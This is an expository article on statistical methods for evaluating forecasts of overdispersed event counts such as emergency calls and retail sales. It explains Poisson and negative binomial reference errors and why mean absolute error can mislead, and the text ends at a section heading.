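# Evaluating forecasts of overdispersed event counts, and why mean absolute error can mislead

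## Event counts, arrival rates and overdispersion

An event count is the number of times something happens in a fixed period, such as calls to an emergency line in a day, units of a product that a shop sells in a week, or earthquakes above a given magnitude in a region in a year. Ambulance services, retailers and seismologists forecast such counts. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is an average error, very often the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the forecast and the actual count. Counts vary by chance around even the best forecast, and larger counts vary more, so a large error may come from a poor forecaster or from a series with high, noisy counts. Telling these apart requires knowing how much counts vary on their own, which depends first of all on the arrival rate.

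The arrival rate, μ, is the expected number of events in a period, given what the forecaster could know beforehand. Nobody observes it directly. An emergency line with a rate of 100 calls a day may receive 93 on Monday and 112 on Tuesday even if the rate stays the same.

### Poisson counts

Take a city of a million people, each with one chance in 10,000 of ringing the emergency line on a given day, independently of everyone else. The expected number of calls is 100. Each person contributes either no call or one call, and the variance of that contribution (its average squared distance from its mean) is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of calling. For a tiny p this is almost exactly p. Variances of independent contributions add up, so the total has a variance of 99.99 against a mean of 100. Make the population larger and the chances smaller, keeping the product at μ, and the variance becomes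 equal to the mean. The count then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) μ^y / y!

The approximation is very good. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022), a study of grocery sales, gives a bound of 2p²N for N people on the sum, over all possible counts, of the absolute differences between the Poisson and exact probabilities. For the city, this bound is 0.02. A Poisson process extends the idea to continuous time. Events arrive one at a time and independently at a given rate, so the count in any period has a Poisson distribution.

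The standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean μ is √μ, so a busier line varies by more calls but by a smaller share of its mean. A line with a mean of 100 calls has a standard deviation of 10 calls (10% of the mean), while a line with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2 (50%).

### Forecasts and their errors

Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, set out the standard terms for forecasts of disease cases, which also apply to other counts. A point forecast, f, is a single number. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible count. If the forecast is 100 calls and 112 come in, the absolute error is 12 and the squared error is 144. Averaging these errors over many periods gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error.

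The mean squared error gives large misses much more weight than the MAE does, and the two measures also reward different forecasts. A forecaster minimizes the expected squared error by reporting the mean, and the expected absolute error by reporting the median. Neither measure falls to zero even if the forecaster knows μ exactly, because the count still varies around μ. Real counts usually vary more than Poisson counts.

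### When the rate is itself uncertain

Reviewing research on call centres, Ibrahim, Ye and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and forecasting call center arrivals*, report that the variance of the count in a period is usually much larger than its expected value. Statisticians call this overdispersion. The commonest explanation is that the rate is not a fixed number. Let tomorrow's rate be a random quantity Λ, and let the count Y be Poisson with mean Λ once Λ has taken its value. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into the average variance at a given rate, plus the variance of the mean from one rate to another:

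Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Λ)] + Var(E[Y | Λ]) = E(Λ) + Var(Λ)

The second step follows because the mean and variance of a Poisson count both equal Λ when Λ is given. E(Λ) is the arrival rate μ. Any uncertainty about the rate therefore adds to the Poisson variance.

Suppose half of all winter days are icy, with a rate of 120 calls, and half are dry, with a rate of 80, and the forecaster cannot tell which kind is coming. The expected count is 100. The rate always differs from the expected count by 20, so Var(Λ) is 400 and the count has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500, five times that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

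Rates in practice take more than two values, and a convenient choice for their spread is the gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Give Λ a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k. Its variance is μ²/k. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over all values of Λ gives

P(Y = y) = Γ(y + k) / (Γ(k) y!) × (k/(k + μ))^k × (μ/(k + μ))^y

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This is the negative binomial distribution with mean μ and size k, and by the law of total variance its variance is μ + μ²/k. A smaller k means more overdispersion; as k grows very large the Poisson distribution comes back. The size has a direct reading too. The standard deviation of the rate, as a share of its mean, is 1/√k, so k = 10 describes a forecaster whose idea of the rate is typically off by about 32%. (Some authors write φ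 or θ for k, and some software reports 1/k, which is worth checking before comparing two numbers.) Jongbloed and Koole proposed this gamma mixture for call centres in 2001, and Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Demand for Service*, found that it fitted the calls to an Israeli bank well.

Overdispersion can also arise when events arrive in batches. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, according to Tichy and colleagues, customers buy about 87.5% of items singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes. If purchases themselves are Poisson, the variance-to-mean ratio of the items sold equals the batch size averaged over items rather than purchases. These shares put it at roughly 1.16, modestly above the Poisson value of 1. The ratio is much higher for bathroom tiles, because a shop sells none on most days and then a whole bathroom's worth at once.

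Events can also trigger further events, as when an earthquake causes aftershocks. Ibrahim and colleagues note that one serious accident may bring several dozen emergency calls within minutes. If every event, including those triggered by others, sets off a Poisson number of further events with mean n below 1, then over periods long enough to contain whole cascades the variance is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. With n = 0.5, the variance is four times the mean.

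Occasionally the variance is instead strictly below the mean. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) cites health care settings with appointment booking as an example. Appointments space out arrivals, which makes the counts less variable.

### How the variance grows with the rate

The causes differ in what they imply for busy series. Three variance laws cover most of the ground:

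| Variance | Variance-to-mean ratio as μ grows | Standard deviation as a share of μ |
|---|---|---|
| μ + cμ | stays at 1 + c | falls towards zero, like 1/√μ |
| μ + μ²/k | rises without limit, as 1 + μ/k | falls only as far as 1/√k |
| μ + cμ^γ, with γ between 1 and 2 | rises, but more slowly than μ | falls towards zero, more slowly than 1/√μ |

Events that arrive in batches of a fixed typical size lead to the linear law. The quadratic law follows when the whole rate rises or falls by some percentage. Under the quadratic law, past a certain volume, more events no longer make the count more predictable in relative terms. The general power law lies between the two.

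In measured series, the variance often grows as a power of the mean between 1 and 2. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, divided the day at New York City's 311 call centre into 144 ten-minute periods and calculated the mean and variance of the calls in each period over 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance grew as the mean to the power 1.21, and the fitted line accounted for almost 98% of the variation in log variance. Their law is a pure power of the mean, without the separate Poisson term, so a tenfold rise in the mean raises the variance about 16-fold, compared with 10-fold for a Poisson process and 100-fold under a purely quadratic law. At the Israeli bank, Maman and colleagues regressed the log of the standard deviation on the log of the mean and found slopes from 0.72 to 0.88, which correspond to variance exponents of about 1.45 to 1.75. For hourly arrivals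 at a hospital emergency department, they judged an exponent near 1 reasonable. Because no single γ fits every series, a forecaster has to estimate it for the series at hand.

Overdispersion also depends on the length of the counting period. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which arrivals look Poisson over minutes but not over hours or days, and *Scaling limits for infinite-server systems in a random environment* (2016) derives a level of overdispersion that depends on both the counting interval and the spread of the rate. Suppose a line takes an average of 100 calls a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a single random factor with k = 10 scales the rate for each whole day. An hourly count then has a mean of about 4.2 and a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.4, which is easy to overlook in a short record. The daily count has a ratio of 11, because the Poisson noise in separate hours partly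 cancels in the sum, while the error in the rate is the same all day and accumulates.

### Dispersion around the forecasts

The variance of a whole series divided by its mean is the wrong measure of overdispersion for judging forecasts, because it includes variation that is predictable from the calendar. For example, Poisson daily counts with a rate of 116 on weekdays and 60 at weekends have a mean of 100 over the week. The rate has a variance of 640 across the days, which adds to the average Poisson variance of 100 to give a ratio of 7.4. If the forecasts are 116 and 60, the variance of the counts around the forecasts, divided by the mean, is 1.

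Real series can look far more overdispersed. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) lists daily calls at three call centres. The Israeli centre averaged 960 calls a day with a standard deviation of 52% of the mean, which makes the raw variance-to-mean ratio about 260. The Italian centre averaged 31,258 calls with a standard deviation of 60% of the mean, which makes the ratio over 11,000. Fitting a negative binomial to the raw Israeli figures would give k of about 3.7. That distribution would describe the uncertainty of a manager who knew only the long-run average, and not even the day of the week.

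What matters is the dispersion left around the forecasts. Its simplest estimate is the average, over all periods, of

(y − f)² / f

If f equals the true rate, this average has an expected value of 1 for Poisson counts and 1 + μ/k for negative binomial counts with a common rate. For 100 Poisson counts with a rate of 4, its standard error is 0.15, so a value of 1.4 would be fairly good evidence of overdispersion and a value of 1.1 would be little or no evidence. The forecasts should be made before the counts they are compared with, since forecasts from a model fitted to the same counts will be too close to them.

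To fit k, set the observed squared errors equal to what the variance law predicts:

1/k = Σ[(y − f)² − f] / Σf²

A result at or below zero means the data show no overdispersion. Alternatively, one can hold the mean at f and choose the k that makes the observed counts most probable under the negative binomial distribution, which is less sensitive to a few very large squared errors. Before trusting either estimate, it helps to group periods with similar forecasts and compute the average of (y − f)²/f in each group. Averages that stay constant across the groups suggest the linear law, while averages that rise from 1 in a straight line as f increases suggest the quadratic law.

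All of these estimates mix the forecaster's own error with the dispersion of the counts. When the forecast f misses the true rate μ, the expected value of (y − f)²/f is Var(Y)/f + (μ − f)²/f, and the second term comes from the forecaster's error. A bad forecaster who estimates dispersion this way will therefore conclude that the counts are very noisy.

Ambulance calls in Toronto show how much this can matter. In *Forecasting emergency medical service call arrival rates*, Matteson, McLean and colleagues (2011) studied a service that received about 24 emergency calls an hour. Their baseline, a simple method then in use, averaged four past counts for the same hour of the week, two from the preceding weeks and two from the year before. Their own model, fitted to 2007 calls, combined smooth daily and seasonal patterns with an adjustment for how busy the last few hours had been. On the 2008 calls,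 the average of (y − f)²/f was 1.43 for the baseline and 1.11 for the best version of the model. Fitting to 2008 and forecasting 2007 gave 1.42 and 1.09.

Better forecasting removed most of the apparent overdispersion. Part of it was noise from averaging only four counts. An average of four Poisson counts has a variance of μ/4, which adds about 0.25 to the measure even if the rate never changes. The rest of the improvement came from following real changes in the rate, which Matteson and colleagues suspected were related to factors such as bad weather and unusual traffic.

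Dispersion depends partly on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows whether tomorrow will be icy faces a Poisson count with a rate of 120 or 80, while one who doesn't faces a variance of 500. Better information can shrink Var(Λ), but the Poisson variance is much harder to reduce. To get clearly below it, a forecaster would have to know which individuals are about to call or buy, and Tichy and colleagues argue that in grocery retail this would mean predicting individual customers' behaviour to an extraordinary degree.

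### A busy site and a quiet site

In a hypothetical example, a busy call site averages 100 calls a day and a quiet one averages 4. Counts at both sites follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 10, so the rate is equally uncertain at each in percentage terms. It is much more uncertain than in Toronto, where a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.11 at 24 calls an hour implies a k of roughly 200.

| | Busy site | Quiet site |
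|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate μ | 100 | 4 |
| Poisson variance | 100 | 4 |
| Negative binomial variance, k = 10 | 1,100 | 5.6 |
| Poisson standard deviation | 10 | 2 |
| Negative binomial standard deviation | 33.2 | 2.4 |
| Variance-to-mean ratio | 11 | 1.4 |

At the busy site, a day with 150 calls would be five standard deviations above the mean if the counts were Poisson, so it would practically never happen. With k = 10, it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, an ordinary bad day. At the quiet site, the two distributions are hard to tell apart without months of data. Forecasts also have more room to improve at the busy site, where uncertainty about the rate accounts for 1,000 of the total variance of 1,100 (91%), than at the quiet site, where it accounts for 1.6 of 5.6 (29%).

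## The error a perfect forecast would make

Suppose the forecaster at the busy site knows the true mean and predicts 100 calls every day. With k = 10, the forecast will still miss by about 26 calls a day on average. At the quiet site, a forecaster who knows the true mean of 4 will miss by about 1.8. Anyone judging a real forecaster's MAE at either site needs these figures, because even a perfect estimate of the mean leaves this much error.

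### The formula for Poisson counts

The MAE of somebody who always forecasts the true mean is E|Y − μ|, the average distance between a count and its own mean. For Poisson counts it is exactly

E|Y − μ| = 2 e^(−μ) μ^(⌊μ⌋+1) / ⌊μ⌋!

where ⌊μ⌋ is μ rounded down to a whole number. The derivation takes only a few lines. Deviations above and below the mean cancel on average, so each side contributes half of the total distance, and it is enough to work out the part above the mean and double it. Multiplying a Poisson probability by its count gives y P(y) = μ P(y − 1), and therefore

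(y − μ) P(y) = μ P(y − 1) − μ P(y)

When this is summed over every count above the mean, the second term for each count cancels the first term for the next, leaving only μ P(⌊μ⌋). Doubling this gives the formula. The result is old, but Elezović (2026) shows in *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions* that the same cancellation also works for the binomial, negative binomial and hypergeometric distributions.

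For larger rates, the formula is very close to √(2μ/π), or about 80% of the standard deviation. At whole-number rates, this approximation is too high by 8% at μ = 1 and by less than 1% at μ = 10. It is poor for rates well below 1. At μ = 0.1, it gives 0.25, while the exact value is 0.18.

### The formula for overdispersed counts

For negative binomial counts with mean μ and size k, the corresponding formula is

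E|Y − μ| = 2ν (1 + μ/k) P(Y = ν)

where ν is μ rounded up and P is the negative binomial probability. The approximation is again about 80% of the standard deviation, √(2/π) × √(μ + μ²/k). The exact values are:

| Arrival rate μ | Poisson: error | Poisson: share of μ | k = 10: error | k = 10: share of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.77 | 77% |
| 4 | 1.56 | 39% | 1.84 | 46% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 3.52 | 35% |
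| 100 | 7.97 | 8.0% | 26.2 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 25.2 | 2.5% | 251 | 25% |

At a rate of 1, overdispersion of this size hardly matters. At 1,000 it makes the error ten times as large.

The relative error of a Poisson forecast keeps falling towards zero as the rate grows, while with k = 10 it gets stuck at about 25%. At high volumes almost all of the error comes from the gamma-distributed rate. Elezović cites a 1923 observation by von Bortkiewicz that the mean absolute deviation of a gamma variable equals twice its variance times its density at the mean. Dividing by the mean gives the floor:

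2 k^k e^(−k) / Γ(k + 1)

For k = 10, the floor on relative error is 25.0%. For whole-number k, the floor equals the relative error of a Poisson count with a mean of k. So a line with k = 10, even if it takes a million calls a day, is never more predictable in percentage terms than a Poisson line that averages 10. Halving the floor requires k to be about 40.

The floor comes from the quadratic variance law, and other laws don't have one. Three series can all have a variance of 1,100 at a mean of 100 but differ widely in expected error when the mean grows to 1,000. The expected error becomes roughly 84 if the extra variance grows in proportion to the mean, 144 if it grows as the mean to the power 1.5, and 251 if it grows as the square. A value of k estimated at one volume can therefore give a badly wrong reference at another.

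### Equally good forecasts with unequal errors

Tichy and colleagues designed an experiment to show what happens when people compare errors without working any of this out. They used data from the M5 competition, a public contest in forecasting retail sales, covering 853,720 combinations of product, store and day in April and May 2016. They then constructed forecasts to be equally good everywhere.

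To do this, they worked backwards from the sales. They used an iterative procedure to find a distribution of selling rates that would reproduce the observed frequencies of zero sales, one sale, two sales and so on if every product sold at random around its rate. For each sales figure, they then drew one of the rates that could plausibly have produced it. Sales with a drawn rate near 2 looked like Poisson counts with a mean of 2, and the same was true for rates near 5 and 10. The drawn rates depend on the outcomes, so nobody could have issued them as forecasts in advance. But no department had better forecasts than any other, so a sensible evaluation should find no difference between departments.

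| Department | Mean sales per product, store and day | MAE | MAE divided by mean sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.901 | 0.368 |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.740 | 0.496 |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.244 | 0.766 |

Foods 3 looks worse on MAE, with an error almost four times that of Hobbies 2. When MAE is divided by mean sales, Hobbies 2 looks twice as bad as Foods 3. Depending on the measure, a manager could send data scientists to work on either department's forecasts, even though neither can be improved.

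Both rankings are rankings of sales volume. Poisson noise grows with the rate, but more slowly, so MAE penalizes the department that sells a lot. Dividing by sales to get a percentage doesn't make the errors comparable, because it penalizes the department that sells little.

Each department's MAE should be compared with the MAE expected from perfect forecasts of the same products. That expected MAE has to be calculated for each forecast and then averaged, not calculated from the department's average rate. If every product in Foods 3 sold 2.45 units a day, a perfect forecaster would have an MAE of about 1.2, well above the 0.901 that the constructed forecasts scored. The constructed forecasts scored lower because the department mixes fast and slow products. Expected error rises less than proportionally with the rate, so the average of the errors is below the error at the average rate. The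 same is true of the two call sites. With Poisson counts, their reference errors average 4.8, but the formula gives 5.7 at their average rate of 52. Tichy and colleagues deal with this by sorting forecasts by predicted rate before grading them.

All five authors worked for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasts to retailers and has filed patent applications related to the paper. A vendor has an interest in persuading customers that large errors may be unavoidable. That matters less here because the M5 data are public and anyone can check the expected errors in a spreadsheet. The experiment can't show how close real forecasts come to the Poisson ideal, since the constructed forecasts had Poisson noise built in.

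### Two references, and the gap between them

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?*, report a "Poisson reference" alongside their models' errors. It is the expected absolute error of a forecast equal to the mean if the counts were Poisson, averaged over all the forecasts. A forecaster who knew the rate exactly would still expect to make this error, because the number of people who turn up would vary by chance. The overdispersed reference error is the same calculation with the larger variance estimated from the data. It is the error expected of a forecaster who knows the expected count and how far the rate tends to stray from it, but not tomorrow's rate.

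At the quiet site the two references are 1.56 and 1.84, close enough that the choice rarely matters. At the busy site they are 8.0 and 26.2, so an MAE of 27 is either close to that of a perfect forecast or more than three times as large. Whether better forecasting could remove the difference of about 18 calls depends on why the counts are overdispersed.

Forecasters can sometimes reduce their error with better information. In the example of icy and dry winter days, a forecaster who can't tell which is coming misses by about 20 calls on average. A reliable forecast of ice reduces the average miss to about 8, because the whole difference came from not knowing whether there would be ice.

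In other cases the gap comes from noise. Multiple purchases at Sainsbury's, for instance, would raise the expected error about 8% above the Poisson reference even if the shop knew the purchase rate perfectly. Tichy and colleagues attribute much of the gap they found there to such purchases, although they don't give a breakdown. Economies of scale in staffing depend on the same distinction. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017) distinguishes uncertainty in an estimated rate from demand that fluctuates more than a Poisson process, even though both make the counts look overdispersed.

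Evidence from call centres suggests that the forecaster's ignorance often accounts for a large part of the overdispersion. Steckley, Henderson and Mehrotra (2009), in *Forecast errors in service systems*, found in a large dataset that errors in the forecast rate can be large relative to ordinary Poisson fluctuations. Aldor-Noiman, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2009), in *Workload forecasting for a call center*, describe one source of such errors at an Israeli telecom company. The company's main complaint about its existing forecasts was that they ignored the billing cycle. In its experience, calls from private customers depended strongly on when the bills arrived in the post. A forecaster without the billing calendar would see the resulting busy days as overdispersion, even though the company itself decides when to send the bills.

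"Present information" also depends on when the forecast has to be ready. The same company drew up its staffing forecasts each Thursday for the week beginning ten days later. A reference estimated from next-day forecasts would be unfair to those forecasts, and a reference estimated from them would be too generous to next-day forecasts. The estimate of k should come from forecasts made as far ahead as the ones being evaluated.

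The reference also becomes too lenient if k is estimated from a poor forecaster's errors, such as those of the old method for ambulance calls in Toronto. At 24 calls an hour, the Poisson reference error is 3.9. An overdispersed reference based on the old method's errors would be about 4.7, which would make the old method look close to perfect. Using the errors of Matteson and colleagues' model instead lowers the reference to about 4.1. Because an overdispersed reference is only as strict as the best forecast tried so far, it is worth reporting both references and treating the gap between them as an open question until someone has tested whether more information improves the forecast.

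### Errors below the reference

An MAE can fall below the reference even when nothing is wrong with the data. The reference is the expected error of forecasting the mean, and, as Pang and colleagues point out, forecasting the median can score lower. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.5 a day, forecasting 0.5 gives an expected error of 0.61. Forecasting zero every day gives 0.5, but a shop that stocked to that forecast would have nothing to sell. At the busy site the difference is trivial, with an expected error of about 26.1 for the median and 26.2 for the mean. The expected error of forecasting the median can be used as a true lower bound.

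This becomes a practical problem when counts are very sparse. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) simulated demand on airline routes with average rates as low as 0.08. A crude method used each route's own past average as the forecast, so it predicted zero for a route with no past sales and treated a first sale as practically impossible. It could still sometimes beat a more careful estimate of the mean on absolute error.

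Small samples can also produce misleadingly low errors. If daily counts at the quiet site are independent and Poisson, a perfect forecaster's MAE over 30 days has a standard error of 0.23, so a month at 1.3 instead of 1.56 is unremarkable. At the busy site with k = 10, the standard error over 30 days is 3.7 calls, and it is larger if bad days cluster. Tichy and colleagues advise caution with groups of fewer than about 100 forecasts. If the error stays low over a long record, the counts may vary less than Poisson counts would, as when appointments space out arrivals.

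Stock-outs are another common cause in retail, because shops record sales rather than demand. If demand for a product is Poisson with a mean of 4 a day and the shop never has more than 5 on the shelf, a forecast of 4 has an expected absolute error of 1.15 against recorded sales, compared with 1.56 against demand. The error against sales is smaller because limited stock caps the high counts that would have produced the largest misses.

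Bias can do something similar, because the reference usually comes from the forecast rates. Suppose a forecaster predicts a rate of 0.6 for products that sell 0.3 a day, and the evaluation scores the median of each forecast. The median is zero, so the MAE is 0.3. The reference, which assumes the predicted rate is correct, is 0.6, so overestimating sales twofold makes the forecaster's error look like half the best achievable. Forecasting too low can also lower the MAE. At the quietest bike stations studied by Pang and colleagues, a neural network had an MAE of 0.312 against 0.332 for a statistical model, although its forecasts across all stations added up to 76% of actual trips. Comparing total forecasts with total counts reveals both kinds of bias, unless opposite biases in different groups cancel out.

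Finally, the forecast may have used the counts it is scored against. Copying each observed count into the forecast gives an MAE of zero, and it is easy to include some of the same information by accident. At a site with Poisson counts and a steady rate of 100 per day, using the average of four days to "forecast" one of those same days gives an MAE of about 6.9, below the reference of 8.0. Using the average of four earlier days to forecast a new day gives about 8.9.

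## How little the mean absolute error changes when a forecast is wrong

At the busy site, with k = 10, the correct forecast of 100 calls misses by about 26 on average. A forecast of 110 every day is 10% too high and misses by about 28. A few weeks of data would often be too little to tell which forecast was right.

### Why the error barely moves

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast slightly. The absolute error grows by the amount of the change on days when the count is below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount on days when it is above. The expected absolute error therefore rises at a rate equal to the share of days with counts below the forecast minus the share with counts above it. At the median the two shares are equal, so a tiny change in the forecast leaves the expected absolute error unchanged.

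Now move the forecast a distance b above the median. The only days that have changed sides are those with counts between the median and the new forecast. Their share is about g·b, where g is the probability density near the median (roughly, the chance of any one particular count there). The expected error is now rising at a rate of 2gb, and adding up that rate from zero to b gives

rise in MAE ≈ g b²

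*Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* (Maanan, Dermoune and El Ghini, 2025) derives the same expression using Knight's identity, which splits a change in absolute error into two parts. The first depends only on which side of the old forecast the observation fell, and the second is a correction for observations between the old and new forecasts.

When counts spread out, fewer of them land near the median, so g falls. For a normal distribution, g is about 0.40/σ, so tripling the standard deviation cuts the cost of a given miss to a third. The MAE of a perfect forecast also triples. As a share of the MAE, then, the cost falls ninefold. For small misses it is

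percentage rise in MAE ≈ b² / 2σ²

The exact formula for normal noise comes from the mean of the folded normal distribution, which is what remains of a normal variable after dropping its sign. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give it in a form equivalent to

E|Y − f| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−b²/2σ²) + b(2Φ(b/σ) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. With a mean of 100, it gives these results for the busy site:

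| | Poisson noise (σ = 10) | k = 10 (σ = 33.2) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of forecasting 100 | 8.0 | 26.5 |
| MAE of forecasting 110 | 11.7 | 27.7 |
| Rise | 3.7 (46%) | 1.2 (4.5%) |

Under the normal approximation, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount raise the MAE equally, but real counts are skewed. The exact negative binomial calculation gives an MAE of 26.2 for a forecast of 100, 28.2 for a forecast of 110 and 26.6 for a forecast of 90. Forecasting 10% too low therefore raises the MAE by only 0.4 calls a day, a fifth of the increase from forecasting 10% too high. This is because the median count is 97, which is 7 calls from 90 but 13 from 110.

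A rise this small is also easy to mistake for the effect of slightly noisier counts. In the normal approximation, a perfect forecast at a site with k = 9.1 has the same MAE as a forecast of 110 at a site with k = 10. Even with a year of independent daily counts, an estimate of k would have a standard error of about 8%. So comparing an MAE with its reference error can't reliably detect a forecast that is off by 10% at the busy site, although it would do so quickly if the counts were Poisson.

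### How many days it takes to notice

Suppose a manager keeps both forecasts, 100 and 110, and each day subtracts the absolute error of the first from that of the second. If the daily difference has a mean of d and a standard deviation of s, its average over n independent days has a standard error of s/√n. The average difference equals two standard errors when

n = (2s/d)²

With Poisson noise, d is 3.7 and s is 8.0, so this takes about 20 days. With k = 10, d is 1.2 and s is 9.5, so it takes about 250 days. With that many days, the observed difference would still exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many days. Correlation between days can further increase the number needed. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) points out that naive forecasts sometimes produce correlated differences.

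Overdispersion shrinks the average difference between the two absolute errors but barely changes s, because the errors can never differ by more than 10 calls. In the exact calculation with k = 10, the forecast of 100 has the smaller absolute error, by 10 calls, on 55% of days, and the forecast of 110 does on 35%. The count falls between the two forecasts on the remaining 10%. The difference is the same on a day with 120 calls as on a day with 220, so comparing mean absolute errors is close to counting the days on which each forecast was closer.

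The exact calculation changes the sample sizes a good deal:

| Forecast compared with 100 | Days needed, Poisson | Days needed, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 110, by absolute error | 18 | 90 |
| 90, by absolute error | 20 | 2,500 |
| 110 or 90, by squared error | 16 | 176 |

The figure of 250 days falls between two very different cases. A manager could discover in about three months that the forecast of 110 is wrong, but might not discover the error in the forecast of 90 for nearly seven years.

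In a shorter trial, the worse forecast can easily have the lower MAE. After 30 days with k = 10, the forecast of 90 has a lower MAE than the forecast of 100 about 40% of the time, and the forecast of 110 has a lower MAE than the forecast of 100 about 12% of the time. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) uses an "error rate" of this kind to compare scores, because a score that is best on average for the true model can still rank that model below a worse one in a small sample.

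### Squared error has the same weakness

For any distribution, the expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the count plus the square of the forecast's distance from the mean. If the mean is 100, forecasting 110 instead of 100 adds 100 to the expected squared error, whatever the variance. With Poisson counts, the mean squared error doubles from 100 to 200. With k = 10, it rises 9%, from 1,100 to 1,200. That is about twice the percentage rise in MAE, but mostly because the errors are squared. The square root of the mean squared error rises 4.4%, from 33.2 to 34.6.

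The squared errors of the two forecasts differ on a given day by 100 − 20(Y − 100), so each extra call changes the difference by 20. The standard deviation of this difference is 200 with Poisson noise and 663 with k = 10. Overdispersion therefore increases the spread of the daily differences in squared error but leaves their mean unchanged, whereas with absolute error it shrinks the mean difference and barely changes the spread.

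Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove a general version of this. If a noisier measurement with the same conditional mean replaces the outcome, the expected difference between two forecasts stays the same under squared error and a related family of scores, but the chance of detecting it falls. They also compared professional forecasts of US economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, scoring them against successive official estimates of growth. The forecasts made closer to the quarter in question should be better, and by squared error they were. In all 12 comparisons, the evidence for this was stronger with the most recent estimate of growth than with the first one published, as expected if revisions remove noise.

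For a forecast that is wrong by a share r of the mean, squared error needs

n = 16 (1/μ + 1/k) / r²

independent days to reach two standard errors. For a 10% miss and k = 10, that means 560 days at the quiet site and 176 at the busy one. A site with a million calls a day would still need 160. Without overdispersion, the quiet site would need 400 days and the million-call site would reveal the miss in one.

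Absolute error is just as lopsided at the quiet site, where it takes about 55 days to detect that a forecast of 4.4 should have been 4, and about 860 days for a forecast of 3.6. The expected absolute error follows a straight line between neighbouring whole numbers, so the g·b² rule doesn't apply to forecasts that are off by less than one call. With k = 10, the expected error rises steeply as the forecast moves just above 4, but hardly at all as it moves just below.

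### Two forecasts on the same days

Defenders of MAE can reply that few people need its absolute level. Most want to know which of two forecasts to use, and if both are scored against the same counts, the same noise affects both scores. Although Tichy and colleagues warn about MAE, they call this kind of model comparison the least problematic use of an error measure, because scale affects both forecasts similarly.

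The reply is largely right. If the manager scored the two forecasts on different sets of days, the noise in the two averages would not cancel. In the normal approximation with k = 10, each forecast would then need about 2,300 days, nine times the 250 needed when they share the same days. With Poisson noise, pairing only reduces the requirement from about 30 days to 19, so it helps most where the counts are noisiest. But pairing can't restore the signal that overdispersion removes, so the manager still needs 250 days.

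Even when counts are overdispersed, the comparison remains fair to a forecaster who reports the median. However wide the distribution, with enough days the median will have a lower mean absolute error than any forecast that isn't a median.

The ranking is less reliable for finding out who came closer to the arrival rate. One forecaster might always be 10 calls too high, while another is exactly right four days in five and 40 calls too high on the fifth. The second is closer on average, missing the rate by 8 calls rather than 10. But when both are scored against counts with k = 10, the first forecaster's MAE is 1.2 calls above that of a perfect forecast, and the second's is 3.4 calls above. When misses are small compared with the noise, the amount they add to the MAE grows with their square, so absolute error against noisy counts behaves much like squared error against the rate. Hoga and Dimitriadis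 show that such changes in ranking are unavoidable with absolute error. In one of their simulations, two forecasts had the same expected absolute error against the true outcome, but adding noise with half the outcome's variance made their expected errors differ. The difference was tiny, and they needed samples of 5,000 to 20,000 to show its effects, but false findings of a difference became more frequent with more data.

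MAE is also easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the counts. Tichy and colleagues note that if a shop stocks the median forecast each day, the MAE is the average number of items by which it over- or under-stocks. A mean squared error of 1,100 squared calls has no such practical meaning for a manager.

Mean absolute error is also less sensitive to outliers than squared error. Suppose a motorway pile-up brings 400 calls to the busy site in one day. The forecast of 110 then has a squared error 5,900 lower than the forecast of 100, which cancels the advantage that the forecast of 100 gains on average over 59 days. Its absolute error is lower by 10 calls, which cancels about five days' advantage.

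How much this resistance helps depends on the shape of the noise. Under normal noise, squared error needs only about 64% (exactly 2/π) as many days as absolute error to detect a small miss. The same ratio is the classical efficiency of the sign test, which counts the positive differences and ignores their size. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*, recover the classical result with a newer kind of test. The advantage reverses for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. For the Laplace distribution, one of the cases that Maanan and colleagues study, the density at the centre is so high that absolute error needs half as many days as squared error.

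Absolute error can also work better than squared error when the noise level varies from day to day. *Minimax Optimality of Sign Test for Paired Heterogeneous Data* (2018) shows that the sign test can beat the usual test of average differences when the noise level varies enough between pairs. The effect is similar at a call site where daily counts have a standard deviation of 10 on half the days and 33 on the other half, and nobody knows in advance which days are which. In the normal approximation, absolute error needs about 53 days to separate forecasts of 100 and 110, while squared error needs 96 because the volatile days dominate the squared errors.

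## Choosing which number to forecast: mean, median or quantile

The busy site receives 100 calls a day on average, but 97 or fewer on about half of all days. A forecaster could reasonably give either number as the forecast for tomorrow. A manager who wants enough staff on four days out of five needs a third number, 126. All three correctly describe the same distribution, and the choice of score determines which one scores best on average.

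### What each score rewards

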